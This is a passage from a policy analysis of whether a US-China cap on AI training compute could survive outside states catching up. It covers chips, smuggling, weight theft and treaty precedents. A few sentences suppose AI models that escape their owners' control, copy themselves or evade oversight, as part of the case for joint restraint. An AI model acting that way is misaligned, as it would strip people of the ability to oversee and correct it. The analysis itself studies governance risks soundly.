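| Scher and colleagues | The United States, China and as many others as possible | Deny it chips, impose sanctions and use force if necessary |
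| Finke | NATO members and China | Press it to join, or leave after four months' notice |
| Goldstein and Salib | The United States and China | Threaten China until it accepts a mutual deal |
| OpenAI's proposal | AI companies that agree | No agreed response, since limits rise with safeguards |
| A coalition of middle powers | Countries without the leading companies | Withhold chip-making equipment and memory from the leaders |

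Only Finke's plan clearly lets a party match an outside state, and the party must leave the agreement to do it. The other plans rely on pressure or, in OpenAI's case, leave the problem unresolved. The parties to Finke's agreement could also raise the cap by unanimous consent, as the naval powers did in 1938, but the plan has no formula for raising it.

Whether it makes sense to match an outside state depends on what a country expects to gain from more advanced AI of its own. In 1938 Britain could expect a larger battleship to be of some use against a Japanese one. Finke's exit clause rests on a similar idea, that parties are safer if they stay ahead of a newcomer. Scher and colleagues reject this for superintelligence because they think any country that built it with present methods would probably lose control of it. If they are right, a party that raised its limit to keep up would create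 a second dangerous project. But an outside state could gain a military or economic advantage from AI well short of superintelligence, and a government that feared this would have ordinary reasons to match it.

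## How fast outside states could reach the AI frontier

Finke's proposed notice period and the chip embargo in the draft by Scher and colleagues both depend on how quickly an outside state could train a model as good as the leaders'. China is within months of doing so. Other countries are much further behind, and most could catch up only with chips from a few foreign companies.

A country's total stock of AI chips is at best a rough guide to how fast it could reach the frontier. Many chips run existing models for customers, and Epoch AI finds that the top companies do not use most of the world's AI compute. The effective compute a state could put into one training run matters more. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer with half its rival's computing power but methods twice as efficient has the same effective compute.

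### China's gap with the United States

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, 72% of new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker.

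The gap between the two countries' best AI models is much smaller. Finke assumes it is about seven months. Dan Wang gives six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that it could reach nine months.

China can stay this close with so much less compute partly because American compute is split among several companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10% and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1%. A government that pooled its country's chips in one project could therefore compete with a rival that had much more compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough chips for a leading training run, which at the time meant about 100,000. Getting enough chips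 becomes harder as training runs grow, and CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions by 2030.

Both Finke's plan and the draft by Scher and colleagues would include China as a party. If an agreement covered only the United States and its allies, China would be the outside state, and the parties would start with a lead of well under a year. How fast the rest of the world could reach the frontier matters most once China has joined.

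### The next states

The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models, according to Poleg, who charted Epoch AI's data up to August 2026. In May 2025 Epoch described Germany, Japan and France as having a marginal role in large AI computing clusters. National figures go out of date quickly, and those below are from 2025 and early 2026.

| State | AI chips and data centres | Domestic models | Electricity |
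|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral trained its largest 2025 model on about 3,000 Nvidia H200s | Mistral's, many of them open-weight | Surplus, mostly nuclear |
| Britain | Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with about 5,400 Nvidia chips | Few large ones (Google DeepMind is in London but American-owned) | Expensive |
| South Korea | Deals for more than 260,000 Nvidia chips | LG, Naver, SK Telecom | Mostly from imported fuel and nuclear |
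| Japan | ABCI 3.0, a public supercomputer with about 6,000 H200s | NTT, Preferred Networks | Mostly from imported fuel |
| India | About 38,000 chips in a government programme | Sarvam AI | Growing fast, mostly coal |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | American permission for up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each; a 5-gigawatt site planned in Abu Dhabi | Falcon and K2 (UAE), ALLaM (Saudi Arabia) | Cheap gas and solar |
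| Russia | Sanctions block legal purchases of advanced chips | Sber's GigaChat, Yandex | Plentiful gas and nuclear |

These countries are far behind the largest data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 therefore has the power of nearly 1.2 million H100s. Britain's supercomputer and the cluster Mistral used are both well below a fiftieth of that, which would be about 23,000 H100s.

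South Korea is in a stronger position. Its deals are for newer chips, each at least twice as fast as an H100. They should eventually give the country more than half a million H100-equivalents, nearly half the capacity of Colossus 2. But four companies and the government will share the chips, and a single frontier project would need most of the others to give up theirs.

Several of these governments could afford enough H100s to match Colossus 2, though a company like Mistral could not. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so the chips would have cost about $36 billion.

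Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will have about 15% of the world's AI compute, Europe 5%, and all other countries outside the United States 11%. On those figures, the United States would have about fourteen times as much AI compute as Europe, and a much larger lead over any single European country. *Compute Forecast* says the other countries will probably stay ahead of Europe because some are planning data centres of several gigawatts.

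### Buying, renting and smuggling chips

Buying chips is the fastest way to catch up. Data centres can be built in as little as four months, so a country with money, electricity and an export licence could move from the bottom of the table to the top in a year or two. But sellers can refuse, and the United States can by law restrict sales of chips from Nvidia, which supplies more than 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI (2026).

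China has obtained large numbers of chips despite such restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China.

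The median estimate of China's smuggled chips amounts to more than half of Colossus 2, so smuggling on that scale could supply a frontier project. A smaller country would struggle to smuggle as much, because China has a huge domestic market and many companies that can act as buyers. China's smuggled chips also arrived over several years and went to many owners.

A developer can also rent chips abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. At the time, American controls covered chip sales but not remote access. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in stressing such gaps. The US government evidently shared the concern. In November 2026 it tightened restrictions on chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according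 to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026).

### Making chips

A country that cannot buy chips could try to make them, but it would need a whole industry to do so. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and think any one country would find it hard to cover them all. They also distinguish where a company is headquartered from where it produces. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Hosting either the headquarters or the production may give a government some hold over a chokepoint, though neither guarantees control.

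China has tried hardest to build its own supply chain, and its difficulties show where the chokepoints are.

| Step | Leading suppliers | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google and Amazon (United States) | Huawei's best chip has about half the speed of an H100 |
| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | No access to the most advanced type; domestic versions unlikely before 2030 |
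| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Two generations behind, with limited output |
| Packaging of chips and memory | TSMC (Taiwan) | Huawei depends on larger packages to make up for weaker chips |

The supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is currently the tightest limit on Huawei's AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's total depends on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's that year.

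China would get much further by buying chips than by making them. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

If China is this far behind after years of heavy state investment, India and Russia are very unlikely to make competitive chips this decade. South Korea and Japan have better prospects because they already make memory, chipmaking equipment or materials that others depend on. But both would still need Dutch machines, and replacing Nvidia's designs would take years.

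### Better methods and published models

Chip controls do little to stop an outside state from learning better training methods, which spread as researchers publish papers and change jobs. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but did about as well on several benchmarks, thanks to careful selection of its training data. Those benchmarks measure only part of a model's ability, and the difference in parameters does not imply an equal difference in compute.

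Anthropic argues that compute and better methods are hard to separate, because developers find improvements by running large numbers of experiments. This is probably true of much frontier research, but an outside state needs only to copy improvements that others have found, which takes far less compute. The leading states could slow this copying by restricting research or keeping it secret, but that would also hinder their own science somewhat.

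Open-weight models give an outside state another head start, because it can download one, run it and train it further without paying for the original training. China publishes most of the best ones, and *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how American chips and cloud services around the world help to spread them. Governments could stop developers from publishing new models. If China joined an agreement and its companies stopped publishing, the best open-weight model available would gradually fall behind any models the parties kept private. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are already keeping more of their best models private.

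### Copying outputs and stealing weights

A developer can also train its model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says Chinese companies have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI services to collect answers in bulk. It believes this is one of the main reasons those companies have kept up, though they are its competitors. AI companies can close suspicious accounts, and governments can block access for whole countries. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to end all foreign access to its most advanced models, but later withdrew the order (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Such a ban also hurts allies who use the models legitimately.

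Distillation mostly helps a follower approach the capabilities of the model it copies. It also requires a minimum amount of compute, so a country with hardly any chips cannot get far with it.

Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could close the gap in a day. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Parrack argues that the American lead is unreliable while such theft is possible, and that the leading companies are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state without help.

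A state that stole a model would still need chips to run it. Running a few copies takes far fewer chips than training, but using AI across the state's economy and armed forces would take a great many. Parrack estimates that if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies as China. A small outside state would be at a much greater disadvantage. But even a few copies could pose some dangers, such as helping with a biological weapon or escaping their owner's control.

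### The arithmetic of catching up

A simple formula combines these routes. Suppose the leading states freeze their best models at today's level, and an outside state has a fiftieth of the effective compute it would need to match them. Its computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, and the efficiency of its methods by a factor of *a*. After *t* years it has (*g* × *a*)ᵗ / 50 of what it needs. It catches up when that equals 1, so:

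*t* = ln 50 / ln(*g* × *a*)

If an outside state's computing power doubles each year and its methods become three times as efficient each year, it catches up in about 2.2 years. If an embargo stopped its computing power from growing, catching up would take 3.6 years. With the embargo still in place and its methods improving by only 50% a year (*a* = 1.5), it would take 9.6 years. These rates are illustrative, and recently measured rates are mostly faster.

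Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an Epoch estimate that the efficiency of AI methods doubles every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

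| Yearly growth in chips | Slow progress in methods (1.8) | Central estimate (2.8) | Fast progress in methods (5.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 years | 3.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 2.5 times | 2.6 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 3.3 times | 2.2 years | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |

On the central estimate, a perfect embargo would nearly double the time an outside state needs to reach the AI frontier, from 2.0 years to 3.8. The state would still catch up eventually, because better methods would let it do so with the chips it already had.

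The chip growth rates are worldwide, so they apply only to an outside state that keeps its present share of the world's chips. The efficiency estimate is based on language models from 2012 to 2023, when companies published more of their methods than they do now. Both figures could be far off for a particular country.

The starting gap also depends on what the outside state has to match. A country with 23,000 H100-equivalents has a fiftieth of Colossus 2's compute but only about a five-hundredth of all American AI compute, if the United States has 72% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. Because growth compounds, starting from a five-hundredth instead of a fiftieth would add only 1.2 years if chips grew 2.5-fold a year, and 2.2 years under an embargo.

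China is a rough test of the formula. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. With chips growing 2.5 times a year and methods improving 2.8 times, that gap takes about eight months to close, which is near the seven months Finke assumes. This single match is weak evidence for the formula, especially as Chinese companies have also copied American models.

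A cap on compute alone would not stop the frontier from advancing, because the parties' methods would keep improving. If methods improved equally fast on both sides, the outside state would still reach today's frontier in about two years, but the parties would have moved ahead by then. It could catch up with them only by increasing its compute, which would take 4.3 years at 2.5-fold growth a year. The two-year figure matters if the parties fear a particular level of capability, and the 4.3-year figure matters if they fear losing their lead.

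### How good is the estimate of "a couple of years"?

The 2.0 years in the table is close to Scher and colleagues' estimate that, without enforcement elsewhere, the next country would catch up with the United States and China "likely in a couple of years". This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the starting gap of fifty to one is only an assumption. In two years, a country could close a gap of about fifty to one at current rates, but only eight to one under a complete embargo. No third country is clearly within that smaller gap.

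The estimate is weakly supported. Scher and colleagues give it in one sentence, with a citation but no calculation, and do not name the country or say how far behind it is. Many people measure the gap between American and Chinese models, and their results broadly support the paper's six-month figure for China, but the figure for the next country has no comparable support. The estimate also covers only the time a follower would need to reach the present frontier. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take.

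A country that has to work alone would probably need more than two years to reach the frontier. Much of the measured progress in methods came from the companies whose research an agreement would slow or hide, so an outside state would have fewer new ideas to copy. It would also need engineers who have trained very large models, most of whom work in the United States or China. Chips spread among rival companies would not help a national project much until the government pooled the chips. An effective embargo would add more years.

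The estimate could also be too long. A freeze on training might give American and Chinese companies less reason to buy new chips, and manufacturers would look for customers elsewhere unless governments stopped them. Outside states could then add chips much faster than the world average. AI models that help with AI research might also speed up the search for better methods, including in countries that only rent or download the models.

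The leading states can lengthen their lead somewhat. Anthropic thinks the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028 if it blocked chip smuggling, remote access to restricted chips, and distillation. The lead is now about seven months, with all three continuing. Similar measures should delay a country with far fewer chips for longer, provided nobody there obtains the weights of a frontier model.

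## Whether outside AI growth would break an agreement

An outside country that was still years from the frontier could give a party reason to leave an AI agreement. The United States left the ABM Treaty fifteen years before North Korea first flew an ICBM, because it expected the threat and wanted time to build a defence. A party could reason the same way about a country that had just bought its first large batch of chips.

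### Matching, defence and a lead over several rivals

Outside states' arsenals strained the missile treaties by making a party want a weapon or defence that the treaty banned, or a larger force than it allowed. Each of these has an equivalent in AI, assuming the agreement caps the compute used to train a model.

| What the party wants | Missile precedent | What a compute cap would stop | What the party could still do |
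|---|---|---|---|
| A system as capable as the outside state's | Ground-launched missiles to match China's | Training a model above the cap | Run more copies of the models it has |
| A defence against the outside state's AI | Interceptors against North Korea | Training a stronger model to find and fix weaknesses | Repair software with existing models |
| A lead over several rivals | More warheads than New START allowed | Moving its own frontier further ahead | Buy more chips to run models |

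Unlike the ABM and INF treaties, a compute cap would restrict both attack and defence, because a model that can find software flaws helps both attackers and the engineers who fix them. AI progress in an outside state would therefore give a party more reasons to leave than an outside state's new missile did under those treaties.

Having several rivals at once might matter less for an AI agreement than it did under New START. American planners could add Russian and Chinese warheads together, since both could hit the United States, but two outside models that are each a year behind the frontier do not combine into one frontier model. Copies of models do add up, for example if three countries all use AI to attack the same networks. A party could respond to that without leaving the agreement, at least under the kind of regime that *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes, which would let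 countries keep running existing models.

### An AI equivalent of the Taepodong launch

North Korea's 1998 launch changed American politics because it surprised analysts. The closest equivalent in AI would be a model from an outside state that was much better than intelligence agencies had thought that state could build. Something similar happened in January 2025, though no treaty was involved, when DeepSeek released R1. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

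Such a model might be a poor guide to what its makers could do next. A developer that relies on distillation can produce a model that scores well on tests without being able to improve on it alone. Similarly, the Taepodong-1 could not have carried a nuclear warhead to the United States. A government that already disliked the agreement would have little reason to emphasize such limits.

An outside state could also build up its AI slowly, as China built up its missiles, by adding data centres that satellites can see. The parties would then have time to amend their agreement, although the United States and Russia had such time between 2007 and 2013 and made little use of it. A damaging cyberattack by an outside state's AI would make the parties much less patient, just as the September 2001 attacks quietened opponents of missile defence.

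Much would depend on when an outside programme counted as a threat, as it did in the American forecasts about North Korea. A government could treat an AI programme as a threat when the outside state orders chips, starts construction, finishes a training run or carries out the first convincing test. Finke counts from when the state has the chips and begins to build. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as unusual growth in compute or AI doing much more of the research on AI. Wagman intends these signs to prompt the two countries to slow their own work, but they could also check a claimed emergency against a similar list for outside states.

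### The case that an agreement would erode

AI capability spreads faster than missiles did. China and North Korea took many years to develop ICBMs, but a third country with enough chips might reach today's AI frontier in about two years. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, repeat three contrasts between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew: private companies lead AI development, AI is digital, and it changes quickly enough that a negotiation can be out of date before it ends.

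Barnett estimates that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. If a dangerous model leaked to an outside state, the parties would have to watch small clusters everywhere, and they could never be sure that the state had deleted every copy.

A pause also makes the frontier easier to reach as chips accumulate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's ideas, which account for 81% of its progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower has less to absorb as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

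Compute doubles every six months in the model, even during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumed work after two years would have 16 times as much as at the start. Gan assumes four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research would run four times as fast. It would catch up in 5.7 months, even though the gap in capability had not changed. The other country therefore has less time to react and must spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth that cost after about 19 months. If monitoring were half as expensive, it would last nearly 32 months. Both periods are much shorter than the five-year pause the AI Futures Project proposed.

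These figures are illustrative, and the initial 12 months is an assumption. Gan is also writing about a party that cheats. An outside state would not have to hide from inspectors or hold back, but it might find chips harder to get, which matters because growth in compute shortens the time in the model.

Compute caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the search for better AI methods, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). The paper takes a catalogue of past innovations and calculates how many of them developers could have made under various caps. It also suggests that American export controls will not dramatically slow this search, because rival states already have enough hardware for current innovations.

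Finally, any party that wanted to leave could find an outside state to blame. A claim about what a foreign AI model can do is harder to refute than a claim about China's missiles, which could be counted. Results vary with the test, and the government making the claim could keep its best evidence secret. Companies would reinforce such claims by publicising the progress of foreign competitors, because a cap on AI would cost them money.

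### The case that it would last

Most outside states would depend on the parties for chips. North Korea and China, by contrast, built missiles largely in their own factories, so Washington had no component it could withhold to stop them. According to Barnett, new chips would also be considerably easier to track than those already sold, because few factories make them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would attract members by denying the most advanced chips to countries that stayed out. This incentive would weaken if outside states learned to make competitive chips themselves, a possibility that Barnett and Scher raise in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Few countries other than China could do so this decade.

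The United States and China might also both want to stop the outside state, whereas the parties to the missile treaties rarely did. Russia had little to fear from North Korea's missiles, and in 1963 Khrushchev refused to discuss limiting China's bomb programme with Kennedy. Wagman argues that neither Washington nor Beijing gains if someone loses control of AI that can copy itself, evade oversight or help cause a biological catastrophe. Such a loss of control would threaten both countries wherever it began.

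Leaving would also have a large downside, because it would free the treaty partner from its limits, as in the launcher example. If the United States left an agreement with China because of a third country, it would give up limits on a close rival to stay ahead of a country that is probably years behind. Russia took more than a decade to show new weapons after the United States left the ABM Treaty, but China could respond in AI within months.

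### The nuclear precedent for joint control

The best test of whether two rivals can work together to hold other countries back is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognised five nuclear powers and committed its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. Scholars usually described it either as a grand bargain, in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament, or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else.

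The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman combine the two accounts in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), using a game-theoretic model, which works out each government's best choice given what the others do. Most countries preferred a world with few nuclear powers and were willing to comply if others did. A few wanted the bomb anyway, and the superpowers had to coerce them, which they could do only because there were so few. The superpowers' readiness to use coercion also reassured the countries that complied, which might otherwise have worried about falling behind a neighbour.

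Coercion required the United States and the Soviet Union to engage in what Coe and Vaynman call collusion. The superpowers had to share the burden, and each had to trust the other not to exploit its efforts. If Washington had punished an ally for seeking the bomb, for example, Moscow could have offered that ally its help. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers turned to collusion because their allies France and China had become much harder to manage after acquiring nuclear weapons. They tested the theory on cases in which states failed to join or comply with the NPT, and concluded that the treaty and its enforcement had substantially reduced the spread of the bomb, which earlier studies had doubted.

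Bell et al. (2023) credit American policy with persuading or coercing West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to give up their nuclear programmes. In 1963 Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are only nine today.

The NPT has also had failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave, reversed its decision before the notice ran out, and left for good ten years later. In *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews introduced and partly written by Maddux and Macdonald (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti argues that the superpowers enforced the rules only when they had no more urgent priorities. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, partly because India was useful against China. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the United States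 needed Pakistan. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, said of US objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

Nuti also doubts that troublesome allies were the main reason for collusion. In his view, the superpowers began to cooperate once each could destroy the other, and Moscow cared above all about keeping the bomb from West Germany. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what would make AI competition stable. If they are right, the United States and China may have to feel more threatened by each other before they cooperate against anyone else.

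The United States and China are still mostly helping others to obtain AI. American companies sell chips to the Gulf states, and Chinese companies publish open-weight models. The Cold War superpowers did the same with nuclear technology in the 1950s, sharing it with allies including France and China, and only later worked together on safeguards, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019). Gheorghe describes how suppliers' competition for customers contributed to India's nuclear programme. Either government would find it hard to stop the spread of its AI while the other was gaining customers.

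Comparison with the NPT also makes an AI agreement look easier to sustain than it would be, because the NPT let the United States and the Soviet Union keep and enlarge their own arsenals. Each could still overwhelm any new nuclear power, so India's bomb gave neither of them a reason to leave. But a compute cap would hold the leaders at a level that others could reach. The NPT could also survive a few failures. Scher and colleagues point out that their draft agreement must prevent superintelligence from appearing even once, a much higher standard than the nuclear powers ever met.

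### Loss of control or defeat

Whether a party should leave when an outside state catches up depends on what it fears from AI. If it fears a superintelligence that nobody can control, leaving would only create a second dangerous project. Suppose each project beyond the cap has an independent 10% chance of losing control of its AI. If the party leaves and starts its own project, the chance that at least one loses control rises from 10% to 19%. The party would do better to stay and help stop the outside project, since losing control of its own AI would be no less dangerous to it.

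This argument weakens if the party thinks it is more careful than the outside state, because it might then hope to build a controllable AI first and use it to stop the other project. Governments and companies are prone to such confidence, and they would have to judge their own safety work in a hurry. The argument also assumes that an outside project would bring the world closer to superintelligence, but many projects would not.

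If governments mainly fear military or economic defeat, the reasoning behind the exits from the ABM and INF treaties applies directly, and a party can gain by matching the outside state. It should still ask whether permitted models could meet its needs, as General Selva did about missiles in the Pacific. Running more copies of a slightly weaker model may be enough for many military tasks.

Most governments will fear both an AI catastrophe and falling behind a rival, and one fear can override the other. In the starting scenario of Gan's model, uninterrupted development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, yet a government that discovers a rival's secret advance in time still resumes development. Gan builds in this response through the value that governments place on recovering their strategic position. That assumption is believable for two countries that have been preparing for war with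 each other over Taiwan.

Another reply to the argument about control is that the parties may need frontier AI to defend against an outside state's AI. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model gives this reply some support. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic said in April 2026 that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 40 organisations, later about 150, including NATO. If an outside state had a model that good and the parties had only weaker ones, the state's hackers might find such flaws first.

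This resembles the strongest argument against the ABM Treaty, that the treaty forbade the only available defence. The argument is less persuasive for AI, at least at first. The parties would start with better models than the outside state and far more chips to run them on, so they could repair a great deal of software before it caught up. A stronger model would also be of limited use against some threats. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to use than to stop. A defender facing a superintelligence that had escaped control might need another that stayed under control, which nobody yet knows how to build.

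The parties could allow one jointly supervised model above the cap for defence, much as the ABM Treaty allowed each side one interceptor site. But the same model could also be used for attacks. The Fudan analysts cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic sent six engineers to the US National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and plan offensive cyber operations. China would hardly accept an American assurance that such a model was only for repairs.

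### Objections from middle powers and China

Under an agreement run by the United States and China, most countries would face rules they had not written. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, notes that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Wedding Photo in Beijing* objects that the two powers are already deciding who may buy advanced chips and on what conditions, while countries such as Australia can only watch.

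These countries have practical reasons to worry. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI would expose their economies and political systems to decisions made elsewhere. Winter-Levy and colleagues recount that the United States temporarily banned foreign access to Anthropic's best models less than two weeks after the company had extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. A country that had just been through this might well distrust a promise of supervised access in return for giving up its own frontier models.

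Resentment among other states could weaken the agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* warns that a club of advanced states risks deepening the divide between rich and poor countries, as critics say the nuclear rules did. India objected to the NPT as discriminatory and eventually built an arsenal outside it. A middle power that thinks an AI agreement is meant to hold it back has more reason to ignore the cap and buy smuggled chips.

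The Fudan analysts were responding to a different proposal, Anthropic's June 2026 call for leading companies to slow down together if they could verify one another's restraint. They argue that a pause would extend Anthropic's lead by making it harder for new competitors to enter the market. They also argue that a pause could not cover the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers working on AI, and that companies' calls for one could become tools of geopolitical rivalry. Anthropic had cited the INF Treaty as evidence that verification was possible. The analysts reply that missiles were a stable technology, while developers update AI models every few months or weeks.

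Their point about coverage is weaker for frontier AI, since few start-ups or universities have enough chips to train it. The objection about entrenchment is stronger, and it would still apply to an agreement that included China, because a freeze would protect leading Chinese companies but keep them behind American ones. Chinese opinion is not uniform, however. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security studies centre, argues in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) that the two countries should work together on governing AI.

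### Four possible remedies

An escalator clause would let the parties raise the cap without giving up inspections. This makes most sense if they mainly fear defeat. The main risk is that a higher cap would also help the outside state. In Gan's model, the follower gets most of its early progress from the leader, so each increase would give it more to copy and could soon lead to another increase.

The parties could instead lower the cap as methods improved. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies both figures to the draft cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

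| Years after signing | Cap needed if methods improve 3-fold a year | Cap needed if they improve 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²² |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 7.7 × 10¹⁶ |

Even at the slower rate, the cap would fall within about four years to a level that 16 H100 chips could reach in just over a week. Inspectors could not find every cluster of that size, especially in outside states. Barnett therefore thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would also need restrictions on research, and notes that researchers could move to countries that refused to enforce them. A falling cap would also widen the gap between what the parties were allowed to do and what an outside state could do.

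Open membership would address the cause of the strain by letting outside states join the agreement. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier explains how the superpowers could combine general rules with threats and bribes for individual states, many of which wanted the bomb because of a local rival. An AI agreement could similarly offer chips, access to models or protection against a neighbour.

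An agreement could fail if the United States and China recruited other countries into separate clubs, because a country with offers from two rival AI suppliers has little need to accept limits from either. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, without the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). A month later, The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters report that Washington was preparing to make dozens of governments choose between this framework and an American-led coalition. Kazakhstan had joined both.

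Joint enforcement matters most, because the other remedies depend on it. An outside state that can still buy chips has no strong reason to join, and the parties would have to keep raising their cap to stay ahead of it. If the United States and China both refused to supply a country, it would need years to replace that supply.

Recent nuclear diplomacy suggests how such cooperation could end. Russia helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and supported sanctions on North Korea. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes how Russian support faltered after the United States left the Iran agreement in 2018 and largely collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia needed weapons from Iran and North Korea and began to shield both countries. China has hindered new UN sanctions on North Korea since 2018 and now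 buys much of its oil from Iran. In AI, the difficult cases would be China's ties with Russia and American ties with the Gulf states. During a crisis over Taiwan, China or the United States might decide that a friendly state with its own frontier AI was more useful than their agreement with each other.
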